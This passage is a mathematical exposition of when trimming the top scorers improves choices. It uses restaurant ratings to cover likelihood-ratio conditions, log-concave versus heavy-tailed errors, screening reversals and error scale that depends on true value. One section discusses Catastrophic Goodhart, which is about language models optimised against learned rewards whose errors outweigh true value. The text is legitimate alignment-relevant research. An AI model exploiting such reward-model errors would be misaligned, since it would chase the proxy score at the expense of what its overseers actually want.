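Cross-multiplying gives f(x | v) × f(y | w) ≥ f(y | v) × f(x | w). Now choose any level c, and add up both sides over all values v above c and all values w at or below c, weighted by how common those values are. Let a be the chance that a restaurant with score x is worth more than c, and b the same chance for score y. After division by a common factor, the sum becomes

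a × (1 − b) ≥ b × (1 − a)

which simplifies to a ≥ b. Since c was arbitrary, the higher score dominates. (Milgrom's own theorem has strict inequalities throughout.) For the converse, suppose the ratio is lower at x than at y for some pair v and w. In a city where half the restaurants are worth v and half are worth w, the higher score then makes the larger value less likely.

Dominance can therefore hold in one city and fail after a change in its mix of restaurants. Suppose that restaurants are worth 2, 5 or 8, and that a hundred have a rating of 9 and a hundred a rating of 8:

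| Rating | Worth 2 | Worth 5 | Worth 8 | Average | Average after the worst close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

Before any closures, a rating of 9 dominates a rating of 8, since it gives a better chance of a meal worth at least 5 and of one worth 8. But it raises the chance of a 5 by a larger factor than the chance of an 8, so the likelihood ratio is not monotone. If health inspectors close every restaurant worth 2, the restaurants rated 8 have the higher average, and trimming those rated 9 raises expected value. A visitor who relies on the pattern from before the closures will still choose a restaurant rated 9.

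Milgrom also extends the result from single signals to ranges of signals. If the likelihood ratio is strictly monotone, learning that a score lies in one band is better news than learning that it lies in a lower band, even if the two overlap. This applies to a visitor who compares the top 10% of restaurants with the band between the top 1% and the top 10%.

The working paper by Mattsson, Voorneveld and Weibull (2004), *Better may be worse*, which a journal published in 2007, applies a similar condition directly to choice among several alternatives. It shows that a version of the monotone likelihood ratio is sufficient, and essentially necessary, for it to be optimal always to choose the alternative with the highest signal. Two restaurants are enough to see why. A visitor knows that one is worth v and the other w, with v > w, but not which is which. If their scores are x and y, the odds that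 the restaurant with score x is the better one are

[f(x | v) × f(y | w)] / [f(x | w) × f(y | v)]

These odds are at least even for all x > y exactly when the likelihood ratio between v and w never falls as the score rises.

Mattsson and colleagues also find that a chooser can be worse off when the alternatives improve. Suppose one restaurant is worth 10 and another 7, and each score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.7. The higher scorer is nearly always the better restaurant and is worth 9.996 on average. If the worse restaurant improves to 9, it gets the higher score about 16% of the time, and the average worth of the higher scorer falls to 9.84. The higher scorer is still the best choice, because normal errors satisfy the likelihood-ratio condition.

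### Why log-concave errors are safe

A chooser rarely knows f(s | v) for every true value, but may know something about the errors. Suppose the error is independent of true value and has density g. A restaurant worth v then gets score s when its error is s − v, so f(s | v) = g(s − v). For v > w, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

log g(s − v) − log g(s − w)

As s increases, the log of the likelihood ratio changes at a rate equal to the slope of log g at s − v minus its slope at s − w. Since v is larger than w, the error s − v lies to the left of s − w. If log g is concave, its slope never increases from left to right, so the difference is never negative and the likelihood ratio never falls. The argument doesn't use the base distribution, so the guarantee holds for every mix of true values.

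Conversely, if the ratio never falls for any pair of values, the slope of log g can never increase, so log g must be concave. Among errors that are independent of true value and added to it, only the log-concave ones therefore have a monotone likelihood ratio, as *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (Vaeth, 2025) notes. Log-concave errors include normal, logistic and double-exponential errors.

The double-exponential distribution, whose density falls by the same proportion with every extra unit of error in either direction, is a borderline case. If no restaurant is worth more than 10, scores of 12 and 15 imply the same expected true value, because moving from 12 to 15 multiplies the density by the same factor whatever the true value is. The value curve is therefore flat above 10, and trimming there makes no difference to a visitor who draws only from scores above 10.

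For normal errors there is an exact formula for the slope of the value curve. Let the error have variance σ². Among restaurants with score s, the weight on true value v is proportional to its frequency in the base distribution times exp(−(s − v)²/2σ²). Only one part of this expression depends on both s and v, namely exp(s·v/σ²), and a small increase in s raises it at a proportional rate of v/σ². High values gain weight relative to low ones, and the mean changes by the covariance between V and V/σ²:

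dE[V | U = s] / ds = Var(V | U = s) / σ²

A variance cannot be negative, so the curve never falls. In the earlier example with normal true values and equal variances, the variance of true value given the score is one half and σ² is 1, so the slope is one half, as found there.

The slope can also exceed 1. If half the restaurants are worth 2 and half are worth 8, and the error has a standard deviation of 2, a restaurant with a score of 5 is equally likely to be either kind. The variance of its true value is 9, and the slope is 9/4. At a score of 12 the restaurant is almost certainly worth 8, and the slope is about 0.0002. Trimming among such high scorers would barely lower expected true value, but it would not raise it.

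The earlier list of single-review and 36-review restaurants had a reversal even though every error on it was normal, because the errors did not share a single σ², as the formula requires. Pooled, they are a mixture of two normals with s.d.s of 3 and 0.5, and the logarithm of that mixture's density is not concave. As errors get larger, it drops steeply at first and then much more gently, once nearly all the remaining errors come from single reviews.

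### Reversals under ordinary-looking errors

Many error distributions that seem reasonable are not log-concave. Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, prove that whenever true value has a limited range and varies at all, some error distribution makes a lower score dominate a higher one. They explain in a companion paper, *Updating Toward the Signal*, that this error distribution can be symmetric around zero with a single peak, so that small errors are at least as likely as large ones.

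Milgrom fixes the errors and considers every base distribution, while Chambers and Healy fix the base distribution and look for errors that cause a reversal. So if restaurant quality is bounded, a visitor who knows exactly how it varies across a city still cannot rule out a reversal without also knowing something about the errors in the ratings.

The companion paper shows that if true values and independent errors are both symmetric and single-peaked, the expected true value given a score always lies between the overall average and the score. People often take this moderate updating as a sign that a rating works properly, but it doesn't rule out a reversal, where a higher score means a lower expected value. In a city where the average restaurant is worth 5, a score of 8 could mean an expected value of 7 and a score of 9 an expected value of 6. Chambers and Healy note that moderate updating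 doesn't guarantee the absence of reversals, or vice versa.

### When a stricter journal publishes worse papers

A reversal between two scores doesn't always make trimming worthwhile, because the visitor may be drawing from a wide pool. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019) study cutoffs directly in *A Bias of Screening*. In their opening example, 10% of the papers a journal receives deserve a C+, 40% a B−, 40% a B+ and 10% an A−. Referees grade a paper correctly with probability 0.8 and otherwise err by two grade steps, up or down with equal probability.

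Only 5% of the papers get an A or A+. Four fifths of these are B+ papers that referees happened to overrate, and the rest are A− papers. If B+ counts as 6 and A− as 7, their average true grade is 6.2. If the editor lowers the bar to A−, another 8% of the papers pass, all of which deserve their A−. The journal then publishes more papers, and their average rises to 6.69. Publishing only the papers graded A− would raise the average by another 0.31, to 7. This trims the top 5% of papers from a pool of the top 13%, and the formula gives the same gain, 5/8 × (6.69 − 6.2) ≈ 0.31.

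The effect occurs because B+ papers are four times as common as A− papers. Even a small chance of a lucky grade means that more B+ papers than A− papers end up at the very top.

Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for every bounded distribution of true value, some symmetric error produces an extreme reversal. The options that pass one cutoff are on average almost as good as the best possible, while those that pass a higher cutoff are no better than the options as a whole. Their construction uses large but rare mistakes. Suppose that restaurants' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and that 98% of scores are exactly right, while 1% are 11 points too high and 1% are 11 points too low. Restaurants with scores of at least 9 have an average true value of 9.08. Those with scores of at least 11 are all mistakes, so they are a random sample of all the restaurants and average 5. The stricter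 cutoff also makes the choice riskier, because the s.d. of true value among the restaurants that pass rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Displaying every score above 10 as a perfect 10 would hide these mistakes without correcting them.

This can happen even when the site is highly accurate overall, and greater accuracy increases the contrast. As the site makes fewer mistakes, the average above the lower cutoff approaches 9.5, while the average above the higher cutoff stays at 5.

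Lagziel and Lehrer show that raising the cutoff can never lower the average true value by more than the difference between the largest and smallest possible errors. If errors stay within 2 points either way, the loss is at most 4 points. They also show that reversals cannot occur at low cutoffs. With those errors and an average true value of 5, raising the cutoff is safe as long as it stays below 3, because every restaurant it removes is worth less than 5. The risk is mostly at the top of the ranking, where trimming takes place.

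Noise itself is not useful. Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that if the same errors are scaled down, and the cutoff is adjusted so that the same share of options passes, the options selected with the smaller errors dominate those selected with the larger ones. This holds for any joint distribution of true value and error. For a given true value, an option passes if its unscaled error exceeds a threshold. Shrinking the errors lowers that threshold for options worth more than some crossing value and raises it for options worth less, so more of the fixed number of places go to better options. If the journal's referees erred by one step instead of two, the top 5% of papers would average 6.73 instead of 6.2.

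With a fixed cutoff, the comparison can go the other way because the number of options that pass also changes. Lu and Smits show that if true values and errors are independent and normal, and more than about 80% of options would pass without any error, adding some noise raises the average true value of those that pass, partly by excluding options that are just good enough. An editor who accepts 85% of papers could therefore make more wrong decisions even as the average quality of accepted papers improves.

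### Heinsalu's error density, step by step

Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, a note that a journal published in 2020, connects these two lines of work with a single error distribution. True value lies between 0 and 1. The error e is independent of it and has a density made up of a triangle resting on a rectangle:

g(e) = 1 − (2/3)e for e between 0 and 1, and 1/3 for e between 1 and 2

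These errors are never negative, but reflecting their density about zero and halving it would make it symmetric without changing the comparison that follows.

Take a restaurant with a score of 2. If it is worth v, its error is 2 − v, which lies between 1 and 2, where the density is always 1/3. Every true value is equally compatible with this score, so the visitor learns nothing from it. For a restaurant with a score of 1, the error is 1 − v, and the density is

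1 − (2/3)(1 − v) = (1 + 2v)/3

This is three times as high for a restaurant worth 1 as for one worth 0. A score of 1 is therefore good news and a score of 2 is no news, so the lower score dominates the higher one. If μ and σ_V² are the mean and variance of true value, the two expected values are

E[V | U = 1] = μ + 2σ_V² / (1 + 2μ), and E[V | U = 2] = μ

With true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, these are 0.583 and 0.5. The same error density produces the reversal for every distribution of true values on this range that has some variation.

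This does not yet make a stricter cutoff harmful. Scores go up to 3, and above 2, a higher score implies a higher expected true value because it rules out more of the low values. A score of 2.8 requires a true value of at least 0.8. If true values are evenly spread, restaurants scoring at least 1 are worth 0.59 on average, and those scoring at least 2 are worth 0.67.

To get a reversal in cutoffs, Heinsalu constructs a second error whose chance of being at least e equals g(e), which is possible because g starts at 1 and never increases. With probability 2/3 this error is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and with probability 1/3 it is exactly 2. A restaurant worth v then scores at least 1 with probability (1 + 2v)/3 and at least 2 with probability 1/3, so passing a cutoff of 1 or 2 gives the same information as the corresponding exact score did before.

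With evenly spread values, the two thirds of restaurants that score at least 1 are worth 0.583 on average, and the one third that score at least 2 are worth 0.5. Excluding those that score at least 2 from the first group raises its average to 0.667. Lowering the cutoff improves the whole distribution of true value among the options that pass, as well as its mean, which strengthens Lagziel and Lehrer's result. Heinsalu also gives a version in which the error has no such lump at a single value.

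Such a complete reversal requires fairly large errors. Heinsalu proves that if every true value in some range is possible, and the range of errors is no wider than the range of true values, a lower score can never dominate a higher one. Either some low values are possible at the lower score but not at the higher one, or some high values are possible at the higher score but not at the lower one. The average true value can still fall as the score rises. If the mistakes in the 98%-accurate city are 4 points instead of 11, restaurants scoring at least 9 are worth 9.40 on average, but those scoring above 10 are worth only 8.

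Another of Heinsalu's results covers a class of reversals. If true value has an upper limit and, beyond some size of error, the error density falls by a smaller proportion with each extra unit, then among scores above a certain threshold, every lower score dominates every higher one. Double-exponential errors, which give a flat curve, are the boundary case.

Heinsalu cites tax records as evidence that reversals occur in practice. In data from Alstadsæter and colleagues (2019), people in the lowest tenth by disclosed wealth have more total wealth than those in the next tenth, because more of them hide assets and they hide more. This reversal is at the bottom of the ranking, so it would give no reason to trim the top.

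### Choosers who dislike risk

A rising value curve rules out gains from trimming only for a chooser who cares about the average. In the example where restaurants rated 8 are always worth 5 and those rated 9 are worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the higher rating has the higher mean. Suppose a visitor's utility is the square root of true value, so that a very bad meal weighs more heavily than a very good one. The restaurants rated 9 then have an expected utility of 0.6 × √10, or about 1.90, while those rated 8 have a utility of √5, or about 2.24. This visitor gains by excluding the restaurants rated 9, although doing so lowers expected true value from 6 to 5.

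Dominance prevents this, because it holds exactly when the curve rises for every utility that increases with true value. Lagziel and Lehrer consider a chooser who accepts or rejects each option and gets nothing from those rejected. They prove that a cutoff rule is optimal for every increasing utility if and only if any higher-scoring group of options dominates any lower-scoring one. Heinsalu points out that the theorem needs strict versions of these conditions, since ties can make other rules equally good.

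If the chooser is known to be risk-averse, meaning that their utility is concave, the theorem holds with second-order dominance, a weaker condition, in place of first-order dominance. Utility is concave if each extra unit of value adds no more utility than the one before. One distribution *second-order stochastically dominates* another if every chooser with increasing, concave utility weakly prefers it. On the ladder, second-order dominance lies between first-order dominance and a rising value curve.

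The weaker condition doesn't help a chooser who wants a guarantee for every base distribution. As Milgrom notes, the two kinds of dominance coincide when only two true values are possible, so guaranteeing either kind requires a monotone likelihood ratio.

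## Errors with heavy tails

Suppose every restaurant in a city is worth between 0 and 1, but a site's scores have no upper limit, and one restaurant scores 100. A restaurant worth 1 would get that score with an error of 99, and a restaurant worth 0 would get it with an error of 100. If errors are normal with an s.d. of 1, an error of 99 is about 10^43 times as likely as an error of 100, so the restaurant is almost certainly a good one. If errors have a heavy tail, the two errors can be almost equally likely. In that case, the score gives almost no information about the restaurant, and its expected true value is close to the city average.

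When errors are log-concave, as normal errors are, expected true value never falls as the score rises. Heavy-tailed errors are never log-concave, and they tend to make expected true value fall as the score rises at the very top of the ranking. This happens even when errors are independent of true value, so that good and bad restaurants have the same chance of a lucky score.

Statisticians have studied this effect as a problem about outliers. According to *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* (2006), de Finetti observed it in 1961, Lindley described it in 1968, and Dawid (1973) established conditions under which an extreme observation, made up of an unknown quantity plus error, stops influencing the estimate of that quantity. O'Hagan (1979) studied the rejection of outliers within a sample. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution*, review fifty years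 of this work, which treats an outlier as a conflict between sources of information. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) reports that heavy-tailed models usually resolve the conflict in favor of the source with the lightest tail. With normal distributions, the estimate is a compromise between the sources and may be a value that neither supports.

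The visitor can judge a restaurant from its score and from the typical quality of restaurants in the city. If errors have the heavier tail, an extreme score has no influence, and the best estimate is the typical quality. If true values have the heavier tail, the best estimate stays close to the score. Statisticians usually welcome outliers losing their influence, because it protects their estimates from bad data. It is less welcome to a visitor who ranks restaurants by raw score, because the outliers are then at the top of the list.

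### Cauchy errors in full

Suppose half the restaurants are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth 0. Each restaurant's score is its worth plus an error from the Cauchy distribution, whose density at e is 1/(π(1 + e²)). The curve is bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that the distribution has no mean or variance. The chance of an error above a large x is about 1/(πx), so errors above 100 are about a tenth as common as errors above 10.

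A good restaurant with score s has an error of s − 1, and a bad one has an error of s. Since the two kinds are equally common, the expected true value is the good restaurants' share of the density at s:

E[V | U = s] = (1 + s²) / [(1 + s²) + (1 + (s − 1)²)] = (1 + s²) / (2s² − 2s + 3)

The slope of this curve has the same sign as 1 + s − s², so expected true value peaks at a score of s = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, where it is 0.724. It falls to 0.552 at a score of 10 and 0.505 at a score of 100.

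The peak lies exactly at the 75th percentile. Scores above 1.618 go to 32.4% of good restaurants and 17.6% of bad ones, which averages 25%. (The average is exact because 1.618 and 0.618 are reciprocals, so their arctangents add up to a right angle.) Plotted against the rank u, the value curve is

m(u) = 1/2 + x / (2√(4 + x²)), where x = sin(2π(1 − u))

The curve is nearly a sine wave. It starts at 0.5, dips to 0.276 at the 25th percentile, returns to 0.5 in the middle, peaks at the 75th percentile and ends at 0.5 again. The very worst-scoring restaurants are as good on average as the very best-scoring ones.

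A draw from the top 25% is worth 0.648 on average, and so is a draw from the top half. The best top share to draw from is the top 37.5%, which is everything with a score of at least 1 and is worth 2/3. Exclusion changes these results as follows:

| Excluded first | Draw from the top half | Draw from the top 25% | Best of 64 | Highest scorer of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.524 | 0.502 |
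| Top 1% | 0.650 | 0.653 | 0.539 | 0.517 |
| Top 10% | 0.666 | 0.696 | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Top 25% | 0.648 | – | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Excluding the top 1% barely helps any visitor here. The decline begins at the 75th percentile, so restaurants just below the top 1% are hardly better than those in it. Excluding the top 10% adds about 0.05 for the visitor who draws from the top 25%, but 0.14 for the visitor who picks the highest-scoring restaurant.

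Excluding a small top slice helps more when the score is accurate. If every error is a tenth as large, the curve still peaks at the 75th percentile, but the peak rises to 0.99. The curve is still at 0.97 at the 90th percentile, then drops to 0.65 at the 99th. Excluding the top 1% now raises the expected true value for a visitor who chooses the highest scorer of 1,000 from 0.52 to 0.66. A draw from the top 25% gains only about 0.015, from 0.94 to 0.95, because 96% of such draws would already fall below the excluded slice.

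A visitor who uses best-of-N could also look up fewer restaurants. Gui and colleagues find that the best N in this example is 5, which gives an expected true value of 0.629. Looking up 64 restaurants and excluding the top 25% gives a higher value, 0.723, but the visitor has to know where the expected true value peaks.

### Three regimes for bounded values

The rate at which the error density falls far out in its upper tail determines what happens at extreme scores. Let λ be the limit, as the error grows, of the proportional rate at which the density falls per unit of error. For a normal error, this rate grows without limit, so λ is infinite. For a double-exponential (Laplace) error of scale b, the rate is always 1/b, so λ = 1/b. For a Cauchy error, the rate is about 2/e at a large error e, so λ = 0.

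Now compare a restaurant worth v with one worth 0 at the same extreme score. The restaurant worth v needs v units less error, which multiplies its likelihood by about e^(λv). Each true value therefore keeps its original frequency times this factor, and Gui and colleagues prove that, for bounded true values and independent errors, expected true value approaches

E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)]

as the score grows. This gives three regimes:

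| Error distribution | λ | Expected true value at extreme scores | If V is 0 or 1 with equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | the highest possible value | 1 |
| Laplace with scale 1 | 1 | a plateau between the mean and the maximum | 0.73 |
| Student-t, Pareto, log-normal | 0 | the overall mean | 0.5 |

Normal and Laplace errors are log-concave, so the value curve never falls with them. With the heavy-tailed errors in the last row, the curve must eventually fall if some selection by score beats a random choice.

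Even then, expected true value may not start to fall until there are many options. The Student-t family runs from the Cauchy distribution, with one degree of freedom, to the normal, with infinitely many. When V is 0 or 1, expected true value peaks at N = 5 with one degree of freedom, at 11 with three and between 22 and 24 with five. Gui and colleagues also simulated choices from up to 512 options, with evenly spread true values and correlations between score and value from 0.5 to 0.95. When errors had 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, expected true value eventually declined at every correlation, but later and by less when the correlation was higher. With 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising at N = 512, although by the theorem it must eventually return to the mean. A visitor comparing only a few hundred restaurants therefore has no reason to exclude the top-scoring ones when errors have tails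 that light.

A small share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to make expected true value fall at the highest scores. Suppose V is 0 or 1, and 999 scores in a thousand have normal errors with an s.d. of 1, while the other has a Cauchy error. Expected true value rises to 0.97 at a score of about 4.3, then falls to 0.61 at a score of 6. Only about three restaurants in 10,000 score above 4.3, so the fall hardly affects best-of-N when N is small. A curve that rises throughout a test on a hundred restaurants may therefore still fall in a larger pool.

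Errors can have heavy tails overall even when each one is normally distributed. In an example by the AI Safety Camp team, each option's error is normal with mean zero. Its standard deviation is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with a mean of about 3.3, and the chooser can't see it. The team tried true values distributed uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and true values from a standard normal distribution. In both cases, expected true value is highest at scores quite close to zero and falls back to the overall mean at high scores.

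This happens because larger s.d.s are rarer but make large errors much more likely. The s.d. most likely to have produced an error of x grows as x^(2/3), and the tail of the mixture falls roughly as exp(−0.67·x^(2/3)), which is slower than any exponential. In the earlier city with single-review and 36-review restaurants, expected value eventually climbed again because no error s.d. was above 3. With no upper limit on the s.d., a higher score is always evidence of a less reliable rating, so expected value never climbs again.

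### Surviving firms and the hazard rate

*When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) applies the same arithmetic to firms instead of restaurants. In its simulation, each of 50 firms has high skill (1) or low skill (0) with equal probability. A firm's performance is its skill plus a luck term that it draws on entry and keeps for life. Each period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%.

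When luck is normally distributed, the share of high-skill firms among survivors keeps rising. When luck is Cauchy-distributed, the share rises for a while and then drops back to nearly 50%. Firms that have survived 100 periods are then less likely to have high skill than firms that have survived 20, because surviving 100 periods requires an extreme performance, which requires extreme luck. Somebody who wants to copy good practice should therefore avoid copying the longest-lived firms.

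Their explanation uses the *hazard rate* of the luck term, its density at x divided by the chance of exceeding x. When the cutoff c rises slightly, the fraction of remaining low-skill firms that drops out is proportional to h(c), where h is the hazard rate. High-skill firms need one unit less luck, so for them the fraction is proportional to h(c − 1). If the hazard rate rises with x, low-skill firms drop out faster and the share of high-skill firms grows. The reverse happens if it falls. For Cauchy luck, h(0) and h(1) are both 0.637, so the share stops rising at a cutoff of 1, which selects the top 37.5% in the restaurant example. At a cutoff of 3, h(3) is 0.31 and h(2) is 0.43, and each further increase removes a larger fraction of the high-skill firms than of the low-skill ones.

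Denrell and colleagues prove that if errors have a rising hazard rate, average skill increases with every round of selection, whatever the distribution of skill. In the ladder of conditions, a rising hazard rate guarantees a rising cutoff average. It is a weaker requirement than log-concavity, because all log-concave errors meet it and so do some others. With two skill levels, the share of high-skill firms eventually declines if the hazard rate eventually falls, and levels off if the hazard rate becomes constant, as it does with Laplace luck.

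Very high performance becomes uninformative about skill exactly when luck is *long-tailed*. This means that, for any fixed y, the probability that a draw above c also exceeds c + y tends to 1 as c grows. High skill adds 1 to performance, so a high-skill firm performs above c when its luck exceeds c − 1, while a low-skill firm needs luck above c. Among firms that perform above c, the ratio of low-skill to high-skill firms is therefore the chance of luck above c divided by the chance of luck above c − 1. This ratio tends to 1 if and only if luck is long-tailed, and the share of high-skill firms then returns to one half, the same as among all firms. Cauchy, Pareto and log-normal distributions are long-tailed, but the Laplace distribution is not.

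The result requires each firm's luck to persist from one period to the next. If firms draw new luck in every period, the share of high-skill firms rises throughout, even with Cauchy luck. A surviving firm has then passed many separate tests, and the early ones, which had moderate cutoffs, remain informative about its skill. The same applies to a visitor who has several independent scores for each restaurant. With Cauchy errors, averaging 36 scores would be no better than using one, because the average of 36 Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, but counting how many of the scores exceed a moderate level would work well.

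Whether luck has such tails depends on the activity. Denrell and colleagues point out that an unskilled trader can have a spectacular year, but someone who normally runs 100 metres in 15 seconds will never run it in under 10 by luck. They think academic careers may fit their model, because citations have a heavy-tailed distribution and early success attracts further attention. They also say the result matters only to people who care about skill. An investor who will receive a firm's profits, including the part due to lasting luck, should still prefer the best performer, because for that investor performance is the true value.

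### True values without an upper limit

So far true values have been bounded, except in one of the AI Safety Camp team's examples. Without a bound, a very high score could come from a very good option, and the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this for language models trained against a learned reward, which is a score with errors. One of their theorems concerns a chooser who accepts a random option with a score of at least t. It makes these assumptions:

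- True value has a finite mean and is independent of the error.
- The error is *subexponential*, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does. A huge sum then nearly always comes from one huge error.
- The chance that true value exceeds t, multiplied by t^p for some p above 1, becomes negligible compared with the chance that the error exceeds t.

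The accepted option's expected true value then returns to the overall mean as t grows, even though its score grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof divides the options that pass a very high threshold t into four cases by true value. In the first, the true value is extremely low, so the error must exceed t by a wide margin, which is too rare to matter. In the second, the true value is moderate, and the tail of the error is so flat over this range that passing hardly favours one moderate value over another. In the third, true value and error each supply a large part of t, which is far less likely than one big error. In the fourth, true value supplies nearly all of t, which the last assumption makes too rare to affect the average. Almost all accepted options therefore have moderate true values in the usual proportions.

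That last assumption needs a factor larger than t because the rare option that is truly worth t raises the average in proportion to t. So a heavier error tail alone does not bring the expected value of high scorers back to the mean. Suppose true value exceeds t with probability t^(−2.5) and the error does so with probability t^(−2), for all t above 1. Among restaurants that score above 100, about nine in ten got there by luck. But the remaining tenth are worth over 160 on average, so the whole group averages roughly 17, against a city average of 1.7. Among restaurants that score above 10,000, 99% got there by luck and the average is about 167. Excluding the top scorers would therefore lower a visitor's expected value, even though nearly all of them would disappoint.

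El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. With bounded true values and power-law errors, they find that expected true value rises as selection tightens, then drops sharply and returns to its starting level.

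They explain the drop with a property of power laws. If an error exceeds t with probability proportional to t^(−b), then errors above x exceed it by x/(b − 1) on average. A restaurant worth v passes a high cutoff c only if its error is at least c − v, so restaurants of that worth that pass have an average score of

c + (c − v)/(b − 1)

Among the restaurants that pass, the better ones (those with larger v) tend to have slightly lower scores, since they needed less luck to pass.

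Suppose true value also follows a power law, exceeding t with probability proportional to t^(−a). El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation among top scorers tends to 1 if true value has the heavier tail and becomes negative if the error does. The second claim needs correcting, because when a and the error's exponent b differ by less than 2, the constant in their formula has the sign of a − b − 1. The correlation is then negative only if a exceeds b by more than 1. Kwa and colleagues' theorem requires the same margin, and the example above is consistent with it, since a − b is 0.5 there and the average keeps rising.

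El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how selective a chooser can safely be. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.9, the limit is about the top half. A correlation of 0.99 allows the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. These figures are appropriate when true values are bounded and errors follow a power law, but are far too strict in other cases. In their own example with power-law true values, the standard deviation of the errors is 1/256 that of true value, so the rule would set the limit at the top 1/256, but the harm appears only when selecting around one option in four million.

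Denrell and colleagues ran a simulation with normal skill and Cauchy luck, in which average skill again rose and then fell. They conjectured that average skill would keep rising if skill and luck both had falling hazard rates. Kwa and colleagues' theorem refutes this. If a is 4 and b is 2, both hazard rates fall, yet average skill must return to its mean after initially rising. Denrell and colleagues' looser conclusion, that average skill can fall when luck has a longer tail than skill, still holds.

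The AI Safety Camp team compared tails numerically, using a family of distributions whose density falls as the exponential of minus a power of the distance from the centre. A power of 2 gives the normal distribution, 1 gives the Laplace, and anything below 1 gives a heavy tail. The team gave true value and error a standard deviation of 1 each and varied their powers separately. Expected true value grew without limit unless the error had the smaller power and that power was at most 1. When the error's power was 1, expected true value levelled off, approaching 1.41 with normal true values and Laplace errors. When the error's power was below 1, it fell back to the mean.

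Errors can therefore have a heavier tail than true value without doing harm, if that tail is still light enough. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true value grows without limit for any unbounded true value with a finite mean, if the chance that the error exceeds t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance that it exceeds t as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition. Like their other theorem, this one assumes that errors are independent of true value, which they doubt is the case for learned rewards.

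### When true value has the heavier tail

Many things people choose among, such as start-ups, research projects and songs, plausibly have heavy-tailed true values. If errors have lighter tails, an extreme score most likely reflects an extreme true value, and excluding the top options does the most damage. Suppose true value follows a Pareto distribution in which the best 20% of options hold 80% of the total value. The best 1% then hold 53% of it. If errors are small enough to leave the ranking nearly intact, a random draw from the top 10% is worth 7.3 times the average option. Excluding the top 1% and drawing from the rest of the top 10% reduces this to 2.2 times the average, a loss of 70%, when there were no large errors to guard against.

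A chooser cannot tell from the scores alone whether true value or error has the heavier tail. Each score is the sum of the two, so swapping their distributions leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. In the example with tail powers of 2.5 for true value and 2 for error, restaurants that score above 100 are worth about 17 on average. With the powers swapped, the same number of restaurants score above 100, but they are worth about 180 on average. A heavy upper tail in the scores could therefore equally reflect brilliant restaurants or lucky ones. To tell the two cases apart, the visitor needs either true values for some of the restaurants or outside knowledge of how large the site's errors can get. A statistical model may not settle the matter either. O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the proofs that heavy-tailed models resolve such conflicts fall far short of covering models as complex as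 those in routine use.

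## Errors that depend on the true value, and hidden bad options

When errors are independent of true value, heavy-tailed errors can make extreme scores uninformative, but in the limit the top scorers are still worth as much on average as a restaurant picked at random. If errors depend on true value, the top scorers can be worse than a random pick, even when the errors are normal and the score ranks most restaurants well.

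### Worse options with noisier scores

Suppose half of a city's restaurants are worth 6 and have steady kitchens, so their scores have normal errors with an s.d. of 1. The other half are worth 4 and have erratic kitchens, so their errors have an s.d. of 2. Errors average zero in both groups, so the better restaurants score two points higher on average. A restaurant picked at random is worth 5 on average.

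| Score | Share of restaurants with this score that are worth 6 | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 80% | 5.59 |
| 8 | 67% | 5.33 |
| 9 | 34% | 4.67 |
| 10 | 6% | 4.11 |
| 12 | 0.01% | 4.00 |

Restaurants that score above 8.57 are worth less on average than a random pick. Only about eight in a thousand score that high, but the top scorer among 1,000 is nearly always one of them, and it is worth about 4.2 on average. Excluding the top ten and taking the next restaurant raises the average to about 5.1, and excluding the top hundred raises it to about 5.6, almost the best that any rule based on these scores can achieve. For a visitor who picks at random from the top hundred, excluding the top ten raises the average only from 5.39 to 5.46.

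The reason lies in how fast a normal density falls. For a restaurant worth v whose error has s.d. σ(v), the logarithm of the density at score s is, apart from a constant,

−s²/2σ(v)² + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/2σ(v)² − log σ(v)

At a very high score the s² term outweighs the rest, and its coefficient depends on the size of the errors but not on v. In this city the coefficient is −1/2 for the better restaurants and −1/8 for the worse ones, so the better ones become rare much faster as the score rises. If all the errors had the same standard deviation, the s² terms would cancel, and the next term would favour the highest true values.

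Gui and colleagues call this result "scale beats shift". They assume that true values are bounded, that errors are normal with mean zero, and that the error s.d. varies continuously with true value and peaks at exactly one true value. As the number of options grows, the expected true value of the top scorer then tends to the true value where the s.d. peaks. If the worst options have the noisiest scores, the top scorer in a large enough pool is nearly always one of the worst.

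They tested the prediction with the same simulation set-up as for heavy-tailed errors, in which true values run from −1.73 to 1.73. In one version, the standard deviation of the error fell steadily as true value rose, and was about 7.4 times as large for the worst options as for the best. In the other, it rose with true value by the same factor. They ran each version at six different correlations between score and true value.

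When the best options were the noisiest, expected true value was highest at N = 512, the largest N tested, in all six settings. When the worst options were the noisiest, expected true value peaked and then declined in four of the six. The peaks came at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32 for correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the drops from peak to N = 512 ranged from 1.939 down to 0.600. A random pick is worth zero on average, and no option is worth more than 1.73, so a drop of 1.939 leaves the expected value below that of a random pick.

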